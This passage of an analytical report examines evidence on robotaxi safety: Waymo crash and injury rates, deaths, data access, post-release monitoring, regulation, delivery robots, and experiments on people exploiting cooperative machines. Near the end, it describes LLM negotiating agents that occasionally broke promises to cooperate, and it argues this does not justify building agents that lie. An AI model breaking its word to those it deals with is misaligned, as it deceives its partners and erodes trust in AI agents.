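The 48% reduction is less reassuring than it seems, however, because it combines crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead with those in which it was struck from behind. An ordinary two-car rear-end crash has one driver in each position, so the 169 expected crashes should divide into roughly 85 of each kind. IIHS found that Waymos hit the car ahead at 0.09 times the human rate, which would be about 8 crashes. That leaves 80 in which somebody hit the Waymo, compared with 85 expected. On this estimate, nearly all of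 the reduction comes from Waymos running into fewer cars, while other drivers injure people by running into Waymos about as often as by running into each other.

This estimate is rough because it ignores pile-ups and applies a ratio based on two crashes of any severity to crashes with injuries. If Waymos hit the car ahead at 0.37 times the human rate, the top of IIHS's interval, they would have been struck from behind about a third less often than human drivers. If they never hit the car ahead, they would have been struck about 4% more often. IIHS directly estimates that Waymos were struck 40% less often across crashes of all severities, though the interval just includes no difference. The evidence therefore suggests that people don't run into Waymos much more often than into human drivers, but it doesn't show that Waymo has made this kind of crash rarer.

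One possible explanation is that people are more likely to report a sore neck when a large company owns the other car. Waymo counts any alleged injury, so this could raise its injury figure. But its rate of front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment was only 41% below the human rate. Airbag deployment doesn't depend on what people claim, so exaggerated injuries can't explain much of the result.

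Earlier studies, including one by Goodall (2021), found that automated cars were struck from behind more often than human-driven ones. Those results mostly describe test cars with a person at the wheel, since Waymo's driverless service covered only about 74,000 miles in 2020. Reporting rules may also have contributed. Across all companies in the IIHS data, 262 crashes were front-to-rear, but only 53 were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. A study that counted every bump for automated cars but only the more serious ones for human drivers would greatly overstate the difference in rear-end crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

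The automated car's driving can contribute to a crash even when another vehicle hits it. The automated car hit the other vehicle in 3 of those 53 front-to-rear crashes, but Teoh and colleagues judged it the likely or possible main contributor in 7. In at least four, then, they may have thought the main cause was something the automated car did, such as stopping unnecessarily. In the Scottsdale crash, by contrast, the Waymo was waiting at a red light when the SUV crossed two lanes and hit it, and no change in how the Waymo drove would have helped. To find out how many of these crashes a smoother driving style could prevent, investigators would need to sort them by what the automated car was doing beforehand.

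### Did more assertive driving change the crash rate?

If hesitant driving causes rear-end crashes, Waymo's more assertive style should have reduced them. It might also have caused more crashes at intersections or with pedestrians. Waymo's page gives running totals, so one can subtract the figures through September 2025 from those in the December update, and do the same with the March 2026 update and the June figures. Rates per million miles are in brackets, and the totals for all injury crashes come from Waymo's percentages.

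| Period | Driverless miles (millions) | All injury crashes | Front-to-rear | Intersection | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 (0.74) | 44 (0.35) | 8 (0.06) | 4 (0.03) |
| October–December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 (0.64) | 13 (0.30) | 2 (0.05) | 1 (0.02) |
| January–March 2026 | 49.9 | 34 (0.68) | 16 (0.32) | 3 (0.06) | 1 (0.02) |
| April–June 2026 | 50.7 | 27 (0.53) | 15 (0.30) | 2 (0.04) | 1 (0.02) |

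Taking the last three periods together, front-to-rear injury crashes fell from 0.35 to 0.31 per million miles, and all injury crashes fell from 0.74 to 0.62. Crashes at intersections and with pedestrians did not increase. Supporters of assertive driving would hope for these results, which count against any claim that the new style made Waymo's cars much more dangerous.

It doesn't show that assertiveness made them safer. With 44 front-to-rear crashes before and 44 after, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about a third. The intersection figures are even less certain, because 8 crashes before and 7 after are consistent with a doubling of the rate. The single pedestrian injury added in early 2026 is presumably that of the girl in Santa Monica.

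Some assertive driving also falls in the "before" period, because Riggs noticed the change by June 2025. Waymo was also changing other parts of its software and where it drove. Phoenix accounted for 44% of its miles before October 2025 and 25% afterwards. In San Francisco, where people first noticed the new style, injury crashes fell from 0.88 to about 0.48 per million miles. But Waymo had expanded further into the surrounding Bay Area, where the streets are easier, and the expected human rate fell by more than a quarter too. All of Atlanta's miles fall in the later periods, because Waymo added that city to its comparison only in 2026.

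Minor bumps would be a more sensitive measure because there are many more of them. But NHTSA raised the minimum damage that companies have to report in June 2025, around the time Waymo's driving changed, so a fall in reported bumps after that could be due to the new rule. Waymo could separate the effects of the rule and the software by driving the same streets in the same months with both versions of its software and publishing the crashes for each. Waymo says it doesn't publish crashes by software version because smaller groups give less certain results.

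### Crashes that don't touch the automated car

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them. For example, a Waymo might stop suddenly, and the driver behind might stop in time but be hit by the next car without being pushed into the Waymo. Or a driver might lose patience with a hesitant Waymo, swerve around it and hit a cyclist.

Waymo has a good reason for leaving these crashes out. Police records don't list an untouched human-driven car as part of a crash, so counting untouched Waymos would make the comparison unfair. But without these crashes, the comparison can't show whether a cautious or confusing car causes crashes among other people. Federal rules require a company to report a crash to which its car allegedly contributed, even without contact, but the company has to find out about the crash first, and the driver who braked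 may not know that a Waymo started it.

These crashes would not be visible in citywide totals either. In 2024, Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in the areas IIHS studied, with about 114 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. Human drivers in those areas had 344,262 police-reported crash involvements that year. If Waymo's cars had indirectly caused another 114 crashed vehicles, enough to cancel the gain, that total would have risen by 0.03%. Random variation from year to year is several times larger.

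Waymo could use its own recordings to check whether its cars contribute to crashes between other vehicles. It could compare the number of collisions just behind its cars with the number in the opposite lanes, where drivers have less reason to react to a Waymo. Until somebody makes a comparison of this kind, Waymo's figures are strong evidence about crashes that involve its cars but weak evidence about how those cars affect everyone else. The figures could be missing crashes caused by either driving style, since a hesitant car may provoke risky overtaking and an assertive one may make another driver swerve.

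### Deaths

Zipper (2026) makes the best-known case for doubt in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. Zipper reports that, on this basis, Waymo's death rate is higher than the average American driver's.

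The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that this makes the same mistake as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so an ordinary driver's car is in a fatal crash more often than once per 80 million miles. The article puts the rate at once per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo slightly better than average. It also cites Philip Koopman's method of dividing each death among the vehicles involved. Waymo's share is a seventh of the death in a seven-car crash and a third of the death in a three-vehicle crash, or 0.47 deaths in total. That is one death per 270 million miles, which can fairly be compared with one per 80 million.

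The reply's arithmetic is right, but two crashes are too few to prove much for either side. At the human rate of one fatal crash per 56 million miles, Waymo would have been in 2.3. It was in two, so its true rate could be anywhere from about a tenth of the human rate to three times it. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone.

The details of the two crashes don't suggest that the Waymos were dangerous. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ran into a line of cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo. In the other crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

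Zipper goes too far in concluding that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. Crashes, unlike deaths, are common enough to answer that question. It is also hard to see how Waymo could realistically have 82% fewer injury crashes and 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers but as many deaths, unless its crashes were far deadlier. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that passengers might not wear seat belts. In the IIHS data, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos had somebody unbelted. That could make some crashes deadlier, but it wouldn't affect people outside the car.

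A similar dispute arose in New York in July 2026. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, calls this wrong and points out that the 98 mph crash makes up a third of the statistical case. That implies three crashes in total, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times that of the ride-hail drivers. Ride-hail drivers are a sensible comparison because they drive for a living, but the claim needs far more data.

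### Who controls the data

Liu also told Zipper that he hadn't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis, and said, "We don't have the raw data." Six months later, IIHS published an independent analysis whose results were consistent with Waymo's. Anyone can download the crash list Waymo uses, match it to the federal reports, and see how many miles the company's cars drove in each part of a city. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes in its own announcement, says the company designed its methods with significant attention to making the comparison fair.

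The critics are still right to question the mileage figures. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, so IIHS had to use Waymo's own numbers. Waymo's true crash rate would match the human rate only if it had driven less than a third of the miles it reported, and a deception on that scale seems unlikely. A breakdown of the miles by speed limit, time of day and whether anyone was in the car would be more useful than another total. Researchers also lack records of near misses and of how often remote workers help.

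Zipper and Koopman also object to combining data from old and new software, because a bad update could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo has driven more than half of its miles since October 2025, and its injury rate has gone down, which partly answers the objection. But an average over several months could hide a bad update, and some failures never appear in crash records. Waymo knew of no resulting collisions when it recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses, so a researcher who looked only at injuries would have missed the problem.

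### Fewer crashes per mile, but perhaps more miles

Robotaxis could also increase the amount of driving. In Zipper's example, automated cars are 20% safer per mile but total driving rises by 30%, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo replies that, with crash reductions of more than 80%, total driving would have to increase by over 80% to cancel the benefit. This understates its case, because if every car had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, people would have to drive more than five times as far before injury crashes rose. With IIHS's 68% reduction in all crashes, the figure would be about three times as far.

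Empty miles reduce the benefit but don't remove it. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If each mile in a private car becomes two Waymo miles, one of them empty, the expected number of injury crashes is 2 × 0.18 = 0.36 of what it was. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus or train isn't replacing any driving, and public transport is very safe, so even an excellent robotaxi adds some danger. Waymo's effect on a city therefore depends on how its passengers used to travel, which crash records don't show.

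### Cruise, Tesla and other companies

Waymo's record can't stand in for the rest of the industry. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS data that might have been reported to the police, but IIHS had no mileage figures for Cruise and couldn't calculate a rate. Front-to-rear crashes made up 17% of Cruise's total and 30% of Waymo's, while side-on crashes made up 29% of Cruise's and 17% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged the Cruise car the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of its crashes, and the Waymo car in 16%. These differences are only suggestive, because there were so few crashes and most of Cruise's happened on slow streets in San Francisco.

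A crash rate can't show how a car behaves after a collision or whether its maker will be honest about it, so Cruise's worst crash would look unremarkable in such a table. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise car. The car then rolled about 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped underneath. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

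An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper in January 2026 that there wasn't enough data to draw any conclusions about Tesla or Zoox. Zoox had 10 crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but that number means little without knowing how many miles its vehicles drove. The federal reports cover only American roads, so these comparisons don't include Chinese operators such as Baidu.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says current data collection isn't good enough to track a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. This would be little extra work for companies, since they must already know how far their cars have driven, and it would let researchers judge each company on its own record.

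## Monitoring and adjusting the vehicle after release

A company that changes how assertively its cars drive needs to know within months whether the change made the road safer. Crash counts take years to show that, even for a fleet as large as Waymo's, and people keep adapting to the change in the meantime.

### How many miles a crash count needs

In the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars were struck from behind 0.26 times per million miles. Suppose a new setting raises that rate by 25%, to 0.325, and the company gives the setting to half its fleet. The company wants a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the two settings are equally safe, and detects a real 25% rise 80% of the time (a statistical power of 80%).

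If each half of the fleet drives n million miles, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √((r₁ + r₂)/n), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rates. To meet both conditions, the true difference must be 2.8 times the standard error, which is 1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂)/(r₂ − r₁)² = 7.84 × 0.585/0.004225 ≈ 1,086

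Each group therefore has to drive about 1.1 billion miles, with about 282 of these crashes expected in one group and 353 in the other. Waymo drove 50.7 million driverless miles from April to June 2026. At that pace, with the fleet split in half, the test would take almost 11 years.

| Rise to detect | Miles for each group | Time at Waymo's spring 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 billion | 62 years |
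| 25% | 1.1 billion | 11 years |
| 50% | 300 million | 3 years |
| 100% | 91 million | 11 months |

A growing fleet would shorten these times. But the rate of 0.26 comes from only 13 crashes. If the true rate were half that, the company would need twice as many miles.

Minor bumps are more common, but federal reports have become less useful for counting them. Under the rules in force since June 2025, a company must report a crash with no injuries and under $1,000 of damage if its car hit another vehicle, but not if another vehicle hit its car (Waymo 2025, crash data release notes). Federal reports can therefore omit the gentle rear-end bumps that a hesitant car seems most likely to provoke. Waymo could still publish its own count.

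### What can stand in for crashes

For decades, researchers have measured safety using warning signs, such as conflicts between road users, as a substitute for crashes. In the 1980s, American highway officials published guidelines for observers who counted these conflicts by hand. A substitute has to happen often, and it has to rise and fall with crashes, which is much harder to establish.

Near-collisions are the most obvious candidate. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 that reported a test of two measures on recordings of everyday driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The measures were the distance to the vehicle ahead and time-to-collision, which is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or direction. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were chosen at random, the crash would be rated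 more dangerous 88% of the time using distance and 83% using time-to-collision, compared with 50% by guessing.

Those scores are good, but the task is fairly easy because vehicles that are about to collide are usually close together. The result therefore does not show that a fleet with twice as many close approaches will have twice as many crashes. The recordings are also of human drivers. An automated vehicle reacts faster, so measures based on the recordings may exaggerate its risk of hitting the car in front. They should work better for the risk that a human driver will hit it from behind.

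Near-crashes may also be too rare. The recordings contain fewer than four near-crashes for every crash, and at that ratio a company would still need about 290 million miles in each group. The ratio depends on which minor crashes are counted.

Hard braking is far more common than crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, found that cars connected to the company's Android Auto system braked hard about once every 33 miles on local roads in California, where police recorded about 7.5 crashes per million miles. If drivers behind automated cars braked hard equally often, a test comparing two groups would need only about 9,400 miles per group to detect a 25% rise. Waymo's fleet could drive that distance for both groups in under an hour. A real test would take longer because hard braking comes in clusters, as when one blocked lane affects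 twenty drivers, but it would probably take days rather than years.

It is less clear what a change in hard braking indicates about crashes. Li and colleagues found that stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The link was statistically significant in both states they studied, but about ten times as strong in Virginia as in California. They estimate that a road with 25% less hard braking than a similar one would have about 6% fewer crashes in Virginia and 0.6% fewer in California. They suggest that local traffic, road layout and driving habits could explain the difference.

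Their study also compares roads rather than vehicles. On one stretch of Californian freeway, where traffic joining the road crosses traffic leaving it within 100 metres, the rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average, and there were more than 80 crashes in ten years. That layout is dangerous whoever is driving. But a car that makes drivers behind it brake hard twice as often as other cars on the same road won't necessarily be struck twice as often.

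*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites more relevant evidence, collected at eight junctions with traffic lights over four and a half years. Hard braking there correlated strongly with rear-end crashes, especially when it happened more than 400 feet before the stop line. Hard braking close to the line may be a weaker sign of danger, because many drivers brake late for a red light. A company should likewise record where the driver behind braked and what the automated car was doing at the time.

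Cut-ins and people stepping out in front of the cars are better evidence of adaptation than of crash risk. They show directly whether people have begun to treat the cars differently, but the studies of cut-ins in front of Waymos measured gaps and did not track whether the cut-ins led to crashes. A company could weight each event by how little time remained before a collision became unavoidable, since one person stepping out 12 metres ahead of a car matters more than ten stepping out 50 metres ahead.

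Blocked traffic and blocked emergency vehicles matter even if they don't predict crashes. Delaying an ambulance for two minutes behind a stationary robotaxi may harm a patient more than most collisions would. Companies should report these delays in minutes, and list those to emergency vehicles separately, so that many trivial delays don't obscure a few serious ones.

### Testing a new setting

A company should start with a simulation in which other road users react to the car, rather than with replayed recordings. It should then put people in a driving simulator. Scarì and colleagues did this for a well-known planner in a merging scenario, using encounters between two human drivers as the baseline. They recorded whether merges succeeded, how safe people felt, how they rated the other vehicle's driving and how much effort the encounter took. A planner that avoids every collision can still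 do badly on the last three measures.

The company can then give the setting to a randomly chosen part of the fleet, on the same streets and at the same hours as the rest. A few weeks of this should reveal immediate problems, such as drivers behind braking harder, but not how people learn to behave around the cars, because they can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of 10% of the cars when all of them are cautious. Half the cars are then made more assertive, and pedestrians, unsure which kind is coming, step out in front of only 7% of either kind. The company would find 7% in both groups and wrongly conclude that the setting had no effect.

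To measure learning, the company has to change the setting on every car in a district or city and compare that area with a similar one that keeps the old setting. If hard braking behind the cars falls from 10 to 8 events per thousand miles where the setting changed, and from 10 to 9 in the comparison area, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 event per thousand miles, because the rest of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Roadside cameras in both areas should also record how people behave around human-driven cars, in case they carry new habits over to those cars.

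The trial then has to run long enough for habits to change. Some effects fade as the novelty wears off, as the stares that a car marked "self-driving" drew in Maryland probably would. Others grow as people learn what they can get away with around the cars. If hard braking is 20% lower in the first month but only 5% lower in the sixth, a company that stopped after a month would report four times the lasting benefit. Starting the trial in one district in March and another in June helps to separate learning from the seasons. The effects of learning should depend on how many months each district has had the setting, while bad weather would affect both districts at once.

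Before the trial starts, the company should write down which measures count, how long the trial will run and which results would make it restore the old setting. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad results. It also needs to account for repeated checks of the data, because ten evenly spaced checks of a growing dataset, each at the 5% level, give a false alarm about 19% of the time. That rate is acceptable for a decision to restore the old setting, which may add a few seconds to each trip. A decision to extend the new setting to more cities should need stronger evidence, because a mistake could injure people.

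### How the test can mislead

Simulated people usually react to the car in front of them but learn nothing from one encounter to the next. Suppose simulated pedestrians step out in front of 5% of cars however the cars behave. A very cautious setting will look excellent, because the simulation leaves out the possibility that pedestrians learn to step out in front of 15% of cars, which would triple the delays. An assertive setting may look worse than it is, because the simulated pedestrians never learn to wait. Engineers can repeat the simulation with several assumed amounts of learning, then use the trial to see which was closest. If the preferred setting changes with the assumption, engineers can't choose a setting from the simulation alone.

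A measure can also become misleading once engineers train the software to improve it. A car could reduce hard braking behind it by slowing less for people at the kerb. This would make the drivers behind safer but not the pedestrians, so each measure for following drivers needs a matching one for pedestrians. A trial's average can hide the same trade-off if most encounters are with cars rather than pedestrians or cyclists.

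Rare situations need separate tests. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars pass stopped school buses, and a trial during the school holidays would have missed the fault. If an assertive setting is released with another update, such as better pedestrian detection, the company should give some cars only the other update so that it can separate the two effects.

### Changing something other than the car's risk tolerance

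If people misread a cautious car, the company can make it clearer what the car is about to do without reducing safety margins. The simplest way is to have it brake early and gently. A car travelling at 40 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 31 metres to stop. At 6 m/s² it takes less than 2 seconds and 10 metres, which leaves a pedestrian little time to notice that it is slowing. Early braking is also easier on the driver behind.

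Some designers would add an external light or message to show that the car is yielding. This could help someone who hesitates at the kerb, but everyone nearby can see it, and it doesn't show whether the car in the next lane is yielding. Scarì and colleagues note that researchers have studied such signals extensively with pedestrians, but mostly using vehicles that follow a recorded path and don't respond to them. People may react differently to a car that does respond.

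A horn can warn a pedestrian who is looking at a phone, but it does little about one who has seen the car and knows it will stop, and frequent honking would annoy people along the street. Enforcement is appropriate for people who deliberately obstruct the cars. It is also appropriate for drivers who park delivery vans in traffic lanes, since those drivers create many of the situations in which an automated car has to choose between waiting and crossing a double line.

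Changes to the street can remove the need for some risky decisions. A green arrow for left turns stops oncoming traffic, so neither a person nor a machine has to decide whether a gap is long enough. A loading bay keeps delivery vans from blocking the lane. The arrow leaves less green time for other traffic, and the bay takes space from parking or the pavement. But both changes also help human drivers, and neither depends on how a company tunes its software.

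### Labels and marker lamps

Labels let people see that a computer is driving, and therefore which vehicles they can exploit. In the crossing game, labels prevented collisions with human drivers but made the delays start sooner.

Regulators are considering a blue-green marker lamp to show when a vehicle is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises draft specifications from June, under which the lamps would come on automatically only in fully automated mode and nobody could switch them on by hand. Pedestrians who have learned to trust automated cars need to know when a person is driving, and a lamp would show them this, whereas a sticker or roof sensors look the same in either mode.

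UN rules on the lamps were still unsettled in late 2026. The June draft would have made them compulsory at the front and rear. A draft regulation from September, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, sets requirements for the lamps only "if fitted" and includes a tentative statement that nothing prevents a ban on their use. In October, Japan again proposed compulsory front and rear lamps. Until the drafters agree, manufacturers have no common UN standard and have to check each country's lighting law.

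Supporters argue that the lamps would help police and emergency crews and make the cars more socially acceptable. The argument about police is strong for privately owned cars that look ordinary, because an officer who sees someone at the wheel reading a phone could tell from the lamp whether that person was supposed to be driving. It is weaker for today's robotaxis, which people already recognise. Japan's proposal also cites surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany in which about 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell automated from manual driving. The surveys don't show what people would do with that information.

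The possibility that people might exploit the lamps is a good reason to test them before requiring them. Regulators could allow them in some cities first, then compare how often drivers cut in and pedestrians step out in front of automated vehicles in cities with and without the lamps. If people do take advantage, a lamp visible mainly from close behind might still help the police while being harder for drivers and pedestrians ahead to see.

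### What regulators require

The new UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after release. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, describes three levels of reporting in the draft global regulation: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Vehicles must also store data that investigators can use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says draft guidance from May contains reporting templates and defines thresholds for critical occurrences but adds no obligations.

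These duties will not apply anywhere before early 2027. They also seem better suited to finding faults than to detecting gradual changes in how other drivers behave. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes them as reports of safety-related incidents and system failures, and a driver who cuts in a little closer each month causes neither. The periodic reports could cover such changes if regulators asked for them. The European Commission's October presentation supports broader monitoring of this kind, recommending that near misses and risky behaviour be tracked as well as crashes.

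According to the Department for Transport, British law lets regulators monitor safety data and enforce compliance while vehicles are in use. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains that regulators will use the safety principles for these checks and for the annual assessment of how automated vehicles perform. The detailed rules do not exist yet, but the government expects to have them by the second half of 2027. The first annual assessments will need measures other than crash counts, because there may be too few crashes to study. If British fleets drove 5 million miles in a year and were struck from behind as often as Waymo's cars, there would be one or two such crashes.

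American federal rules focus on crashes. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to a May 2026 Federal Register notice. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on monitoring after release, but it is taking comments until July 2027.

California requires more reporting. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, companies with driverless cars in public service must report their mileage and every immobilised vehicle each quarter (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see an automated car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. But companies have to report braking events only for vehicles they are still testing, although fleets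 in full service meet far more people and braking is the only measure on the state's list that could show within weeks that something had changed. If the state extended the braking rule to fleets in service and required companies to give the date of every change in driving style, outside researchers could check whether a new setting had worked.

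## Applying the lessons to robots and software agents

A delivery robot has to give way to pedestrians or expect them to move, and a software agent negotiating a price has to concede or hold firm. Both choices resemble the robotaxi's choice between caution and assertiveness. But there is less evidence about delivery robots and software agents than about robotaxis, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion.

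### Delivery robots on pavements

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, describe walking alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. Robots had worked there for over a year, so the novelty had largely worn off. People consistently had to move out of the way, and the robots rarely did. To clear a path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking people to let it pass.

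This is almost the reverse of the crossing game, in which pedestrians take priority over a car that always stops. That is probably because stepping around a knee-high machine takes only a moment, so few people would bother to stand their ground. Getting around one is harder for a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, and an earlier field study that Cheon and Shin cite found that robots caused obstructions and accessibility problems.

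In the busier district, which about 650,000 people pass through each day, pedestrians looked straight ahead or talked on the phone. They often didn't notice the robots until the last moment and repeatedly came close to colliding with them. People in both districts touched the robots freely, and in the quieter one some opened the food compartments of robots waiting outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin don't give counts, so we don't know how often people did these things.

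People also help robots. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which passers-by in Tallinn freed robots stuck in snow and children played with a robot's sensors. The number of deliveries a company's robots complete therefore depends partly on help from strangers, which may not last once the robots are a common sight.

### Injuries without a rate

On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and that standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said that up to nine people were injured, and *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the number at nine. Starship blamed night-time lighting,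 an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up. It rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

The robot was far too small to hurt the people on the bus directly. They fell because the driver braked for it, and they would probably have fallen even if the bus had stopped in time. In that case, a record of the robot's collisions would have left out their falls, just as Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its cars.

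Other reports are only allegations so far. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who says a robot repeatedly struck and injured her. It also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who plans to sue over a separate collision.

A few cases like these can't show whether delivery robots are dangerous, because that depends on how far the robots travel and on who would otherwise deliver the food. A courier on foot rarely injures anyone, but one on a moped might. A company that compared its robots only with mopeds would be choosing an easy standard.

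### Robots in workplaces

Brown and colleagues filmed six hours of two cleaning-robot systems in a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient but still disrupted the people around them. When a robot stopped suddenly, people nearby stopped too, unsure whether to go or to wait for it to pass. This is similar to the freezing robot problem but milder, because the robot can still move, although people can't tell when it will. The robots also failed to recognise which people were walking together.

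Brown and colleagues see the same fault in self-driving cars that appear to wait for another driver and then set off just as that driver does. Clearer stops and starts would probably help both machines.

Most airport passengers meet a particular robot only once. Warehouse and hospital staff would meet the same machines every shift, so they could learn within days how a robot behaves, including any behavior they could exploit. Their employer could also train them, mark out lanes and discipline anyone who obstructs a robot, which no robotaxi company can do to pedestrians. Hospital patients and visitors are more like the airport passengers, and some can't move aside quickly. The airport study can't establish what would happen in warehouses or hospitals.

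An employer could measure the risk from its robots more easily than a city could measure the risk from automated vehicles, because the employer knows who works in the building and how long each robot runs. It could record injuries, sudden stops and the minutes staff spend freeing stuck robots, all per thousand hours of operation. The injury rate from the trolleys and forklifts that the robots replaced would serve as a benchmark, much as a reference driver does for automated vehicles.

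### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Economic games can test whether people treat a machine worse when they expect it to be kind. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine such experiments with 1,975 people recruited through an American online labour market. Each person played once for small sums of money, against either another person or an AI that cooperated as often as people did.

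In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player to divide a larger sum. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In Chicken, both players decide at the same time whether to give way. If both give way, they get 70 points each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100.

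| Game | People | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, moving first | 403 in both roles | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, moving second | | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

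People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with it. They cooperated less in games where a player could earn more by betraying a cooperative partner. The difference was not significant in Stag Hunt, where a player who expects cooperation earns more by cooperating too. In a fifth game, Reciprocity, with 326 people, 43% returned a human partner's kindness and only 22% returned an AI's. Those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

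Of these games, Chicken is the most like a contest over who goes first on the road. The AI gave way about as often as people did, so going first earned about 69 points on average and giving way about 55. People who pushed ahead of the AI were therefore maximising their earnings. It is harder to explain why so many of them were generous to each other.

Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, checking only for lower cooperation with the AI. On the usual two-sided test, the results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would narrowly miss statistical significance. The Trust result is large enough to be significant on either test, and it held up in repeat experiments with 422 more people, half of whom were told that the AI was earning money for an institution. In a repeat of Chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than before. The games are good evidence that some people exploit a machine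 when doing so is safe and profitable, but pushing in front of a moving car is riskier than making a choice in these games.

The effect also depends on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 604 Americans who had played the same games. Japanese players moving second in the Trust game cooperated with 66% of humans and 56% of AIs, compared with 75% and 34% for Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese players cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (41%) and AIs (42%).

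It is safer to call exploitation weaker in Japan than to call it absent, as the 2025 paper does, because the 10-point difference in the Trust game could be real even though it was not statistically significant. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, and the players' reported feelings are consistent with it. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. A company should therefore be wary of assuming that pedestrians in Tokyo will treat its cars as pedestrians in San Francisco do.

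### Agents that negotiate and buy

Newer experiments use agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can talk with their partners. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play Prisoner's Dilemma games in which the players exchanged messages before choosing. Some played against people and others against agents built to be selfish, fair or always cooperative. Those in the main comparison knew whether their partner was a person or an agent.

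The fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one and occasionally broke a promise to cooperate. They were the only agents that people cooperated with as much as they did with human partners. People cooperated significantly less with the agents that always cooperated, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy than humans.

The fair agents differed from the others in more than their broken promises, so the experiment can't show that breaking promises earned them cooperation. It therefore doesn't justify building agents that occasionally lie. An agent that openly refused a bad deal might do as well, and would be much easier for its maker to defend.

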